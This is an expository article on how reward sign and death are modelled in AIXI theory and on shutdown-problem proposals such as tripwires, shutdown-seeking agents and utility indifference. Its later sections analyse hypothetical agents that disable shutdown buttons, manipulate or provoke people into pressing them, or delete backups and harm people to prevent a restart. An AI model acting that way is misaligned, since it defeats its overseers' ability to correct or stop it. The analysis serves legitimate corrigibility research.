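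### Which rewards count

The proof depends on how the theory adds up rewards when a history can end. Hutter's earlier definition of value for an unlimited future, called the iterative definition, counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs an environment in which this definition makes the agent choose the smaller of two rewards. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and then zeros forever. Under the iterative definition the first action has a value of 0, because no history that begins with it continues forever, so the agent chooses the second.

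Martin and colleagues use the recursive definition, which counts each reward when it arrives, so the agent takes the reward of 1. Under this definition, death deprives the agent only of future rewards, whereas under the iterative definition it also cancels rewards the agent has already collected. If the rewards were −1 and −0.01 instead, an agent using the iterative definition would choose the −1, because death would cancel it. The two definitions agree when the environment is a measure, because the history then continues forever with probability 1.

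Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, takes no position on whether an environment can have a chance of ending, and refers readers to Martin and colleagues. Leike prefers the recursive definition of value because a program can approximate it more easily. Given enough time, the program can settle on a policy whose value is as close to the best as one likes, although it can't tell when it has done so. The proof in the earlier paper with Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, so that looking further ahead can only raise the estimated value.

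### Certain death in a known environment

An action that is certain to kill the agent before its next percept has value zero, because every term in the sum has probability zero. Martin and colleagues use this to derive two results about AIμ, which knows the true environment and so knows which actions are fatal.

Theorem 7 of "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" shows that if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. The theorem assumes that at least one available action has a nonzero value. Since no reward is negative, that value must be positive, so AIμ prefers that action to the fatal one, which is worth zero. Without the assumption, every action might be worth zero, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the fatal one.

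If rewards are bounded and always negative, and at least one action leads to certain immediate death, AIμ takes such an action (Theorem 8). Any other action has some chance of bringing another percept with a negative reward. No later reward could make up for it, so the action is worth less than certain death, which has value zero.

Martin and colleagues summarise this second result with rewards between −1 and 0, but their proof requires every reward to be strictly below 0. If a reward of 0 is possible, the agent may be able to receive 0 forever, for example by pausing, as the Nintendo program did in Tetris. That is as good as death, so the agent has no reason to prefer dying.

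The theorems don't cover rewards of both signs, but their reasoning extends to that case. The fatal action always has a value of zero, so AIμ takes it if every other action has a negative value. Suppose staying alive gives −1 on each of the next ten steps and +1 on every step after that. With γ = 0.99, staying alive has a value of about 80.9, so the agent stays alive. With γ = 0.9, the value is about −3.0, so the agent takes the fatal action.

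Theorem 7 also covers only death before the next percept. In Leike and Hutter's environment, where no reward is negative, an agent that uses the recursive definition takes the reward of 1 and dies one step later. AIμ with non-negative rewards, which Martin and colleagues call "self-preserving", will accept certain death in return for a large enough final reward.

### The perilous environment

When death is only probable, the agent must compare the values of its actions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a small example, the "perilous" environment. At each step the agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky one, which gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^{−t}, starting from t = 1.

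An agent that always plays safe has a value of

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes the risk receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on. Each discount is therefore multiplied by a survival probability of the same size, and the value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

With the original rewards of 1 and 2, playing safe is better. Subtracting 3 from both makes them −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent does better to take the risk.

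With a reward offset of c, the safe policy is worth 1 + c and the risky one (2 + c)/3. These values are equal at c = −0.5, where both rewards are still positive.

| Offset | Safe reward | Risky reward | Value of playing safe | Value of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

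With an offset of −0.75, the agent accepts a 50% chance of dying at every step even though it never receives a negative reward. Positive rewards guarantee that AIμ avoids certain immediate death, but they don't stop it from taking large risks of dying. An agent with negative rewards can still prefer the safe action. If the safe action gave a reward of −1 and the risky one −4, their values would be −1 and −1.33, so the agent would choose the safe action.

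The example's result also depends on when the interaction ends. If the agent received its reward first and then faced the risk of ending, as the striding robot does, the first reward would be certain and each later one twice as likely as in the original example. The risky policy would then be worth 4/3, and the agent would take the risk with the original rewards of 1 and 2.

### How unusual the reversal is

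Martin and colleagues call the change from avoiding death to seeking it "very unusual", because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number normally does not change an agent's behaviour. Behaviour stays the same under these changes if the environment is a measure, because the interaction then never ends, as in a continuing task. Leike and Hutter stated this condition a year earlier.

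In a semimeasure the offset arrives only while the agent is alive. It adds

c × (γ_1 S_1 + γ_2 S_2 + γ_3 S_3 + …),

where γ_t is the discount on step t and S_t is the probability that the agent is still alive to receive that step's percept. In the perilous environment the bracket is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one. This is the same calculation as for an episodic task whose length depends on chance. The reversal that Martin and colleagues found is therefore the one that led Kobayashi's agents to let the pendulum fall, and it would surprise someone who had worked only with continuing tasks more than someone who had trained walking robots.

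The remedy is also the same, which is to add a death-percept to the perilous environment and subtract 3 from every reward, including the zero that follows death. The risky policy then loses a further 2 after death and is worth −7/3, while the safe policy is still worth −2. The safe policy is better by 1/3, as it was before the shift. With the semimeasure alone, no percept follows death, so a designer cannot apply the offset there and the reward for death stays at zero.

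A programmer writes the rule that ends a walking robot's episode, but AIXI's possible endings come from its mixture ξ. The mixture contains programs that stop producing output, so it assigns some probability to an ending even if the true environment is a heating system that runs forever. A reward offset that doesn't change what AIμ does in such an environment could therefore change what AIXI does, at least until AIXI has learned that the interaction will continue.

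### What AIXI learns by surviving

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its loss is zero after every history and every action, and risky otherwise. They prove that in a safe, computable environment AIXI's estimate of the probability of death falls to zero (Theorem 9). The proof uses the known result that ξ's predictions approach those of the true environment as evidence accumulates. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of ξ's probabilities must approach 1.

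In a risky environment AIXI also comes to estimate a low chance of death, because it can observe its survival but never its death. To show this, Martin and colleagues compare the true environment μ with μ_norm, a version without death. μ_norm divides the probability of each percept by the total for that step, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If μ gives a percept with probability 0.9 and no percept with probability 0.1, μ_norm gives that percept with probability 1.

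After each percept, AIXI multiplies the weights of μ and its twin by the probability that each gave to that percept. The twin's probability is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − L), where L is the loss at that step, so each step the agent survives multiplies the ratio of μ's weight to the twin's by 1 − L. The ratio never rises, and it falls at every step on which the agent could have died (Theorem 10).

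Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% risk of death per step and the other has none. After the agent survives ten steps, the odds of the risky environment against the safe one are 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the agent's belief in the risk has fallen from 50% to 0.35/1.35, or about 26%.

| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long if the risk is real | Belief that the risk is real | Estimated risk of death at the next step |
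|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the risk is real, the chance of death at the next step is 10% in every row. The agent's belief in a risk falls faster when the risk is greater. Surviving ten steps would reduce its belief in a 50% risk per step to about 0.1%, but its belief in a 1% risk per step only to 47%.

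Even odds are a convenient assumption, because AIXI's prior gives shorter programs more weight. If the safe twin's program were ten bits longer than the risky environment's, it would start with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. At a 10% risk of death per step, the agent would have to survive 66 steps before it considered the safe twin at least as likely.

Martin and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since an agent gets evidence only while it is alive. The updating is still correct. Suppose that 1,000 agents begin in the risky environment and 1,000 in its safe twin. After ten steps, about 349 agents in the risky environment and all 1,000 in the safe one are alive, so 26% of the survivors are in the risky environment, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. That probability is too low only for the agents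 in the risky environment, and they receive no evidence that could correct it.

### When survival encourages more risk

Lowering an agent's estimate of danger can change what it does. Suppose an agent in the perilous environment, with its original rewards of 1 and 2, doesn't know whether the risky action can end the interaction or is harmless. Always taking that action is worth 2 if it is harmless and 2/3 if it is dangerous. An agent that assigns probability b to the danger therefore values the risky policy at 2 − 4b/3, which is more than the safe policy's value of 1 whenever b is below 75%.

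An agent that starts with a 70% belief in the danger takes the risk. If it survives, that belief falls to 54%, and after a second survival to 37%, so it has less and less reason to stop. If the danger is real, only a quarter of such agents survive two steps. AIμ, which knows about the danger, would never have taken the risk.

Survival has the opposite effect on an agent that is trying to die. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, except that a dangerous action gives −1.5 if the agent survives it. The agent believes with 80% probability that this action has a 50% chance of killing it, and with 20% probability that it can't kill it. The discounts are again 2^{−t}. The agent tries the action because death would end its negative rewards. Each time it survives, its belief that the action can kill falls, from 80% to 67%, then to 50% and then to 33%. Another attempt is worthwhile only while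 the belief is above 40%, so after three failed attempts the agent stops trying and receives −1 per step from then on. Theorem 8 doesn't apply here, because the agent has no action that is certain to kill it.

### What happens in the long run

Martin and colleagues also prove that if the true environment μ is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of the probability of death at the next step goes to zero over time, whatever actions it takes (Theorem 11). If μ is computable, its safe twin is too, so the twin is one of AIXI's candidates and has a positive weight. A bound due to Solomonoff then limits the total expected squared difference between the predictions of ξ and those of the twin to ln 2 × K(μ_norm). Because this total is finite, the differences must shrink to zero, so ξ's predictions converge to the safe twin's. The proof uses AIXI's particular weights, and Martin and colleagues caution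 that the result doesn't hold for AIξ in general.

They state that the convergence happens with probability 1 under the true environment. This result is weaker than it seems. If the risk stays at 10% per step, the probability of surviving forever is zero, so almost every history ends before reaching any limit. If the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever, the real risk must shrink towards zero along almost all the histories in which it does, and an estimate that also goes to zero is then correct. AIXI's error therefore matters over finite stretches, as in the table, where an agent that has survived twenty steps estimates a risk of about 1% when the real one is 10%. Theorem 10 applies directly to these stretches because it holds for every finite history.

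### The cliff

AIXI's estimate of the probability of death goes to zero only for the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has two actions. One is safe and always brings the same percept, while the other is like jumping off a cliff and is certain to kill the agent.

An agent with positive rewards keeps taking the safe action. While it does, the true environment and its safe twin give the same percepts with the same probabilities, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The agent becomes certain that it will survive the actions it takes, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it. Normalising means dividing by the total probability of all percepts, which is zero after a jump, so the safe twin's behaviour there has to be chosen arbitrarily.

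The perilous environment contains a milder version of the cliff, where a difference of ten percentage points in the prior can permanently change behaviour. An agent that starts with an 80% belief in the danger is above the 75% threshold, so it always plays safe and its belief stays at 80%. If the risky action is harmless, the agent never finds out and forgoes half of the available reward. An agent that starts at 70% takes the action at once and soon learns that it is harmless.

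Martin and colleagues assume that AIXI never jumps off the cliff, but Theorem 7 guarantees this only for AIμ, which knows that the jump is fatal. AIXI would jump if its weights favoured an environment with a large reward at the bottom. More generally, Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and an agent that dies on its first jump cannot correct its prior.

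## Whether missing probability should count as death

A reward offset can turn AIXI from avoiding death to seeking it only if a program that stops producing output counts as the agent's death. Martin and colleagues, including Marcus Hutter, proposed this reading in 2016. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter call it the "mainstream" view, but they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability, or semimeasure loss, tends to coincide with a chance of death. Their earlier *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that probability is missing because the interaction may end at a finite time.

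The question arose when researchers extended AIXI to goals other than collecting reward. Such a goal assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible history. Some of AIXI's candidate programs predict only the beginning of a history and then stop, so the designer has to decide what utility to give an unfinished history.

### Why a silent program may not mean death

A semimeasure can describe any pattern of death probabilities, but this doesn't show that the probability missing from AIXI's mixture is high when the agent is in danger and low when it is safe.

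The missing probability comes from programs that halt or get stuck, and a program can get stuck at a point unrelated to danger. A program that correctly predicts a robot's destruction also doesn't have to stop, because it can keep producing the black image from a broken camera. Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI's estimate of the risk falls as the agent survives, even if the real risk stays the same, which adds to the doubt.

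### Termination, ignorance or defect

Under the termination reading, each candidate literally describes how the history comes about, so the history can end. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure then corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the probability that a history ends at a given point equals the semimeasure loss there.

On the ignorance reading, the history continues, but the candidate gives no information about how. Imprecise probability theory represents this ignorance with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), some have argued that this is a natural way to overcome some of the problems with precise probabilities. Here the set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability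 as the semimeasure does.

Under the defect reading, the candidate programs are prediction tools, none of which has to be true. A program that stops makes no more predictions, so the agent ignores it and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Martin and colleagues used this normalisation to construct a safe counterpart to a risky environment.

If a semimeasure assigns probability 1/4 to each value of the next bit, half the probability is missing. Suppose an agent receives 3 if the bit is 1 and 1 if it is 0. If the missing half counts as death with a payoff of 0, the expected payoff is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. If it represents ignorance about the bit, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, so the expected payoff is between 1.5 and 2.5. Normalisation makes the two values equally likely, so the expected payoff is 2.

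Wyeth and Hutter think that AIXI's mixture could predict better if it redistributed the missing probability, but they see no canonical way to do so. For example, suppose the mixture has two equally weighted candidates. One always outputs 1 as the next bit. The other outputs 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. Normalising the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1/3, while normalising each candidate before mixing them gives it 1/2.

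### The Choquet integral

When an agent doesn't know which distribution in a set is right, the Choquet integral gives it a single number to maximise. For the semimeasures that Wyeth and Hutter study, this number is the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, which is 1.5 in the example with the bit. When a candidate stops, all of its missing probability goes to the worst history that could follow.

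If the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards, the worst history brings the lowest possible reward, m, at every later step. The worst-case value is therefore the value of an environment with a death-state that gives m per step instead of zero. When the discounts add up to 1, it equals

m + (the standard value after subtracting m from every reward),

where the standard value is AIXI's usual one, which counts the rewards up to the end and nothing afterwards. The agent is sure of at least m at every step, and only the rewards above m depend on whether the candidate continues.

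Wyeth and Hutter prove that the standard and worst-case values are equal when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst that can follow is then worth the same as termination. Universal AI theory usually takes rewards between 0 and 1, so the termination and worst-case readings normally lead to the same behaviour. When some probability is missing, the worst-case value is higher than the standard one if every possible reward is positive, and lower if some rewards are negative.

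### The three readings in the perilous environment

In the perilous environment, the safe action brings a reward of 1. The risky action brings 2, but half of the probability over what happens next is missing. Wyeth and Hutter stipulate that this half is a chance of ending, so it counts as death in their example. Without that stipulation, the same probabilities would fit all three readings.

The paper gives the standard values and notes that the worst-case value of always taking the risk is higher than the standard 2/3, because the reward can't be zero. The other figures below aren't in the paper but follow from the definitions.

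The safe policy loses no probability, so its value is 1 under every interpretation. For the risky policy, the sum of each step's discount times the chance of still receiving percepts is 1/3.

- Under termination, the policy is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.
- Under the worst-case reading, m is 1. Subtracting it leaves a reward of 1 per step, worth 1/3, and adding it back gives 4/3.
- Under normalisation, the risky action is certain to bring 2, so the policy is worth 2.

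Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes the safe one −2 and the risky one −1. The safe policy is then worth −2. The risky policy is worth −1/3 with termination and −1 with normalisation. In the worst-case calculation, m is now −2, so the risky reward still exceeds m by 1 per step and the policy is worth −2 + 1/3 = −5/3.

| Reading | Risky policy, original rewards (safe policy: 1) | Risky policy, 3 subtracted (safe policy: −2) | Better policy before and after |
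|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 2/3 | −1/3 | Safe, then risky |
| Worst case | 4/3 | −5/3 | Risky both times |
| Normalisation | 2 | −1 | Risky both times |

The offset reverses the choice only when missing probability counts as termination, because an agent that takes the risk then expects to receive only a third of the discounted offset. Under normalisation the history never ends, so every policy receives the whole offset and loses 3. Under the worst-case reading the offset lowers m by the same amount as every other reward, so the differences from m don't change and every policy again loses 3.

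However, the two stable readings choose the risky policy from the start. If the missing half of the probability is a chance of ending, only about one agent in a thousand survives ten risky steps. The worst-case agent accepts this risk despite its pessimistic rule, because the worst history that could follow still brings a reward of 1 per step. That history can break the environment's rules by giving the safe action's reward to an agent that always takes the risk.

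The worst-case choice also depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible, and even a reward that never occurs can change it. If the list includes 0, which no action ever brings, m is 0 and the risky policy is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from every listed reward lowers the value of both policies by 3, so the agent still plays safe, and no other offset applied to the whole list would change its choice either. With these two actions, the agent takes the risk if the lowest listed reward is less than 0.5 below the safe reward.

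### Giving finished histories a different value

Treating missing probability as termination doesn't require an ending to be worth zero. The zero comes from the standard value function, and Wyeth and Hutter's generalisation lets a designer give finished histories other utilities. A designer who subtracts 3 from every reward can also include −3 for every later step in a finished history's utility, which is the correction used in episodic tasks. The worst-case value is another special case, in which a finished history receives m for every later step.

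The designer can't choose the utilities entirely freely, because some leave the agent without a best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility to be continuous, which means that events far in the future can change it only slightly.

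An undiscounted bonus for ending the interaction violates this condition. If the agent also earns a small positive reward at each step, ending one step later is always slightly better, but an agent that never ends it never gets the bonus.

### What negative rewards do to computability

AIXI's values are incomputable, but a program can sometimes approach them from one side. A value is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to it. Each estimate is a lower bound, but the program can't compute how much higher the true value is.

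The probabilities in AIXI's mixture can be approximated from below. A program that runs the candidate environments for longer and longer might estimate a percept's probability at 0.30, then 0.45, then 0.50. If the percept brings a reward of 1, its contribution to the estimated value rises with these figures, while a reward of −1 makes the contribution fall from −0.30 to −0.45 to −0.50. With rewards of both signs, the estimated value can move in either direction, so no intermediate figure is a guaranteed minimum.

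Wyeth and Hutter show that the standard value is lower semicomputable, meaning that computable estimates can approach it from below, when the rewards are non-negative and include zero. This is generally not true when some rewards are negative. If the designer reverses the sign of every reward, the estimates become upper bounds. The worst-case value remains lower semicomputable with negative rewards, provided that the lowest reward, m, is known, because subtracting m makes every reward non-negative and adding it back afterwards only shifts the value.

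The practical consequences are limited. With negative rewards, a program can still approach the standard value in the long run, which is enough for Leike and Hutter's method of finding nearly optimal policies. Lower semicomputability is useful for proving that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, converges to AIXI as the limits grow. Even with it, the proof depends on the strength of the formal system the agent uses to check its programs.

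The guarantee can also fail when the agent updates its beliefs, because an updated probability is a ratio of two estimates, and the ratio may decrease if the denominator rises faster than the numerator. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal after each new percept, except in cases with probability zero, so the agent can plan without calculating the updated probabilities.

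### Whether to assume the worst

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead and call their analysis exploratory. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the revised paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. He is slightly more favourable to pessimism there, presenting the paper as one line of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance. He also warns that the paper doesn't include complete proofs.

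Better computability is a weak argument for the worst-case value, because it makes the theory easier to work with but isn't evidence about what happens after a candidate stops predicting. A better argument is that an agent can't plan where its candidates don't predict the consequences of its actions, so it should expect less there than it could get by planning. But this supports expecting a mediocre outcome, not the worst possible one.

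With the original rewards of 1 and 2, pessimism makes no difference in the perilous environment. Under every distribution in the set, the risky policy has a value between 4/3 and 2, which is higher than the safe policy's 1. If the designer adds 0 to the possible rewards, the range becomes 2/3 to 2. A pessimist then chooses the safe policy, while an agent that uses the midpoint of the range chooses the risky one.

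### The textbook's position

Judging by Wyeth and Hutter's account, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) leaves open how to interpret missing probability. It offers conjectures and suggestions, including adding finite histories, an idea that Wyeth and Hutter develop. It also suggests a way of calculating expectations that, in one formalisation, is a special case of the Choquet integral.

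The book's introduction was more definite in draft. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) includes an adapted version of the draft's first chapter. The adapted chapter attributes the missing probability to programs that halt and, citing Martin and colleagues, says that one can think of this as the agent's death. It also says that AIXI will not take an action that would test whether it is immortal, which is a stronger claim than Martin and colleagues' theorem about AIμ.

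The same chapter explains that the theory only needs to consider rewards between 0 and 1, because positive linear transformations of the rewards don't change an agent's behaviour. This invariance holds under normalisation and under the worst-case reading. If missing probability means death, it holds only if the reward for being dead is transformed in the same way as the other rewards.

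## Using the reward sign to make agents accept or seek shutdown

People may need to switch off an AI system, and an agent that expects reward from continuing has a reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) studies this as the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that pursues an ordinary goal but stops when someone presses a shutdown button. The agent should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

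### Why the reward sign doesn't settle the problem

Suppose an agent expects a return of 100 from continuing and 0 after shutdown, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can disable the button or press it, and either action gives a reward of −1. Its expected return is 90 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables it, so the agent disables the button. If the return from continuing is −100 instead, its expected return is −90 if it leaves the button alone and −1 if it presses it, so the agent presses the button.

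Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent will give up some reward to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some reward to cause it. Suppose the shutdown reward in the first example is s instead of 0. Leaving the button alone is then worth 90 + 0.1s, so the agent disables the button if s is below 90. If it can also give up 1 to raise the chance of a press to 60%, it does so when s is above 102. Between 90 and 102 it leaves the button alone, but if each action reduced its reward by only 0.1, this range would shrink to between 99 and 100.2. An agent that can manipulate people with little loss of reward will therefore leave the button alone only if the shutdown reward almost equals the value of continuing.

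A reward offset could make continuing and shutdown equally valuable to an agent at the start. For an agent that earns 1 per step, subtracting 1 from every reward makes continuing worth zero, the same as shutdown. But Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent would no longer value the two equally if it won the lottery, because it would then have more to gain by continuing. After a loss, it would have a reason to get itself shut down.

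The discount factor γ also affects how much reward the agent will give up to disable the button. With a reward of 1 per step and a 10% chance of a press, the agent will give up as much as 1 if γ is 0.9, 10 if γ is 0.99 and 100 if γ is 0.999. *The Shutdown Problem* proves a more general theorem, that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

An agent with mostly positive rewards may still accept shutdown if the request lowers the reward it expects from continuing. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a person's request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. If a request makes the agent assign a 2% chance to a catastrophe worth −10,000, the value of continuing falls from 100 to −102, and shutdown is better. This works only if the agent's goal counts the catastrophe as bad. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises people's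 internal satisfaction and learns that drugs produce it. Such an agent would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people, however unhappy its programmers were with the result.

### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI system when it becomes dangerous. Earlier tripwire proposals require designers to specify and enforce a forbidden condition, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because once it was competent enough to destroy itself, it would have an incentive to do that instead of improving itself further.

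"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that AIμ, an optimal agent that knows its true environment, takes a fatal action if one is available and its rewards are negative. Negative rewards could therefore serve as a tripwire that makes a dangerous agent shut itself down. But they don't guarantee that an agent that has to learn about its environment will discover how to do this before it can do great harm. If shutting down is harder than stealing money or copying itself to other computers, the agent may do those things first as a means to shutting down.

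The agent also has no reason to choose a harmless way of ending the episode. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a route to shutdown that takes 10 steps has a return of −9.6, and one that takes 50 steps has a return of −39.5. If the shorter route burns down the building and the longer one uses an off switch, the agent takes the shorter one unless the designer adds a discounted penalty of about 30 or more for the fire. Martin and colleagues call their proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. They consider giving the agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself a significant design challenge.

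### Shutdown as the only goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down, in an environment that makes shutdown difficult until the agent has done useful work. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer to open it in exchange for completed tasks. The agent would do the tasks unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down.

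Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify as a goal than something like human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, or reward the agent in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the agent might learn to value pressing the button, and then disable the button so that it could keep pressing. They suggest that negative rewards might avoid this problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent rewarded for steps towards shutdown stays on to keep collecting those rewards.

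A second argument is that an agent whose goal is to shut down can't keep using resources after it succeeds. By contrast, an agent with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep using resources to check or to make more. The agent seeking shutdown might still try to take control from people first, in case a failed attempt at shutdown left it no later chance. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block such a takeover, so a direct attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. But the barriers that make the agent useful also make a direct attempt less likely to succeed, which weakens this reply.

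The third benefit Goldstein and Robinson claim is that the agent acts as a tripwire. Because the agent uses any dangerous capability to stop, its designers find out about the capability without having to monitor it directly. This depends on the agent having learned the intended goal. They acknowledge that their proposal doesn't help with an agent that behaves well in tests only so that people will release it.

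### Provoking people into pressing the button

Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with too large a reward for shutdown might cause harm to convince its programmers to shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as an environment design problem. If an agent that should draw cute animals draws disturbing images to get switched off, its designers can start again with a better environment. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a slow shutdown, in which the designers first reduce the agent's computing power until it can no longer do anything to speed up the shutdown.

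Slow shutdown can deter an agent from provoking people into shutting it down, but it works better against mild provocations than serious ones. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 per step, its task takes 50 steps and provoking people takes 10. If shutdown then takes more than 40 steps, the agent does better to finish the task, provided it expects people to keep to the slow procedure. They probably could if it had only shown them disturbing images. If it had attacked a hospital's computers, they would have a strong reason to stop it immediately, and an agent that anticipated this would do better to make the attack.

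### Stopping too soon

According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it stops instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an immediate shutdown would show that the designers had built the environment badly, and that the designers should be relieved the agent had no other goal. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, before deploying agents with ordinary goals. The deployed agents would then lack the tripwire that a shutdown goal provides.

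In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the agent shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as a secondary goal, to pursue if it can't shut down. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Designers could set up a website that opens the inner sandbox after a single visit, so an agent that gained unrestricted web access could shut down at once without doing anything else.

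Designers must provide such an exit for every dangerous capability, including any they haven't thought of. After a shutdown, they may also be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system without investigating. Conitzer adds that people could come to depend on a system that works for years and then finds a way to stop.

### Guarding against a restart

If people can restart the agent, shutdown only interrupts its negative rewards. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and people restart the agent after 50 steps. Stopping now then has a discounted return of −60.5. The agent would get a higher return by taking up to 92 steps to make a restart impossible and then stopping for good. It could do this by deleting backups or disabling the people who might restart it, for instance.

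Goldstein and Robinson say that an agent seeking only temporary shutdown might set up cyber defences so that people couldn't disable it permanently while it was off. They think an agent seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. This would be true if nobody intended to restart it, but they also reply to the manipulation objection by saying that designers can start again with a new version. An agent that counted the new version as itself would have a reason to stop them. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an agent that identified itself with all its copies might try to destroy the world to shut them all down.

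An agent may also build other agents that don't seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the first agent would face the same difficulties as human designers and would prefer safe helpers. But if its only goal is its own shutdown, it needs the helpers to be safe only until it shuts down.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Another approach keeps the agent's ordinary goal and pays it at shutdown for what it loses. *Utility indifference*, an article on this method, credits the first version to Stuart Armstrong. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button and acts again. If nobody has pressed it, the agent receives its ordinary utility, U_N. Otherwise it receives a utility for shutting down, U_S, plus the correction

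f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

The expectations E are conditional on the agent's first action. The agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed it, f is fixed and the agent maximises U_S by shutting down. The sign of the ordinary rewards no longer matters, because adding a constant to U_N adds the same constant to f. Marking a supervisor's stop as a truncation has a similar effect, because the learning target then includes the estimated value of continuing.

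A serious side effect of the correction is that, before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press it. For example, an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery won't give up even a tiny amount of reward to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button.

The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin always shows heads when the button is not pressed. E[U_N | not pressed] is then 10, and the correction raises the expected payoff to 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to destructive actions after bad luck so that people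 would press it.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value. Indifference to shutdown is fragile because an agent that values a short and a long history equally will prefer the long one if one extra coin is added to it.

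Thornley's alternative is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It chooses at random between histories of different lengths, and adding a coin to one of them doesn't change this. With some further conditions, this implies that under uncertainty the agent evaluates an option by adding up its expected utility given each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is.

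Suppose an agent gets 5 coins in a short history and 100 in a long one if it leaves the button alone. Disabling the button costs one coin, so the agent would get 4 or 99 instead. The agent adds the amounts for the two lengths, compares the totals of 105 and 103, and leaves the button alone. An ordinary agent would disable the button if that raised the chance of a long history from 50% to 99%, because its expected number of coins would rise from 52.5 to about 98.

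Adding a constant to every reward can't reverse the new agent's choice, because for any given episode length it adds the same total to both options, as in a game that always lasts 200 moves.

### Training results for equal-length preferences

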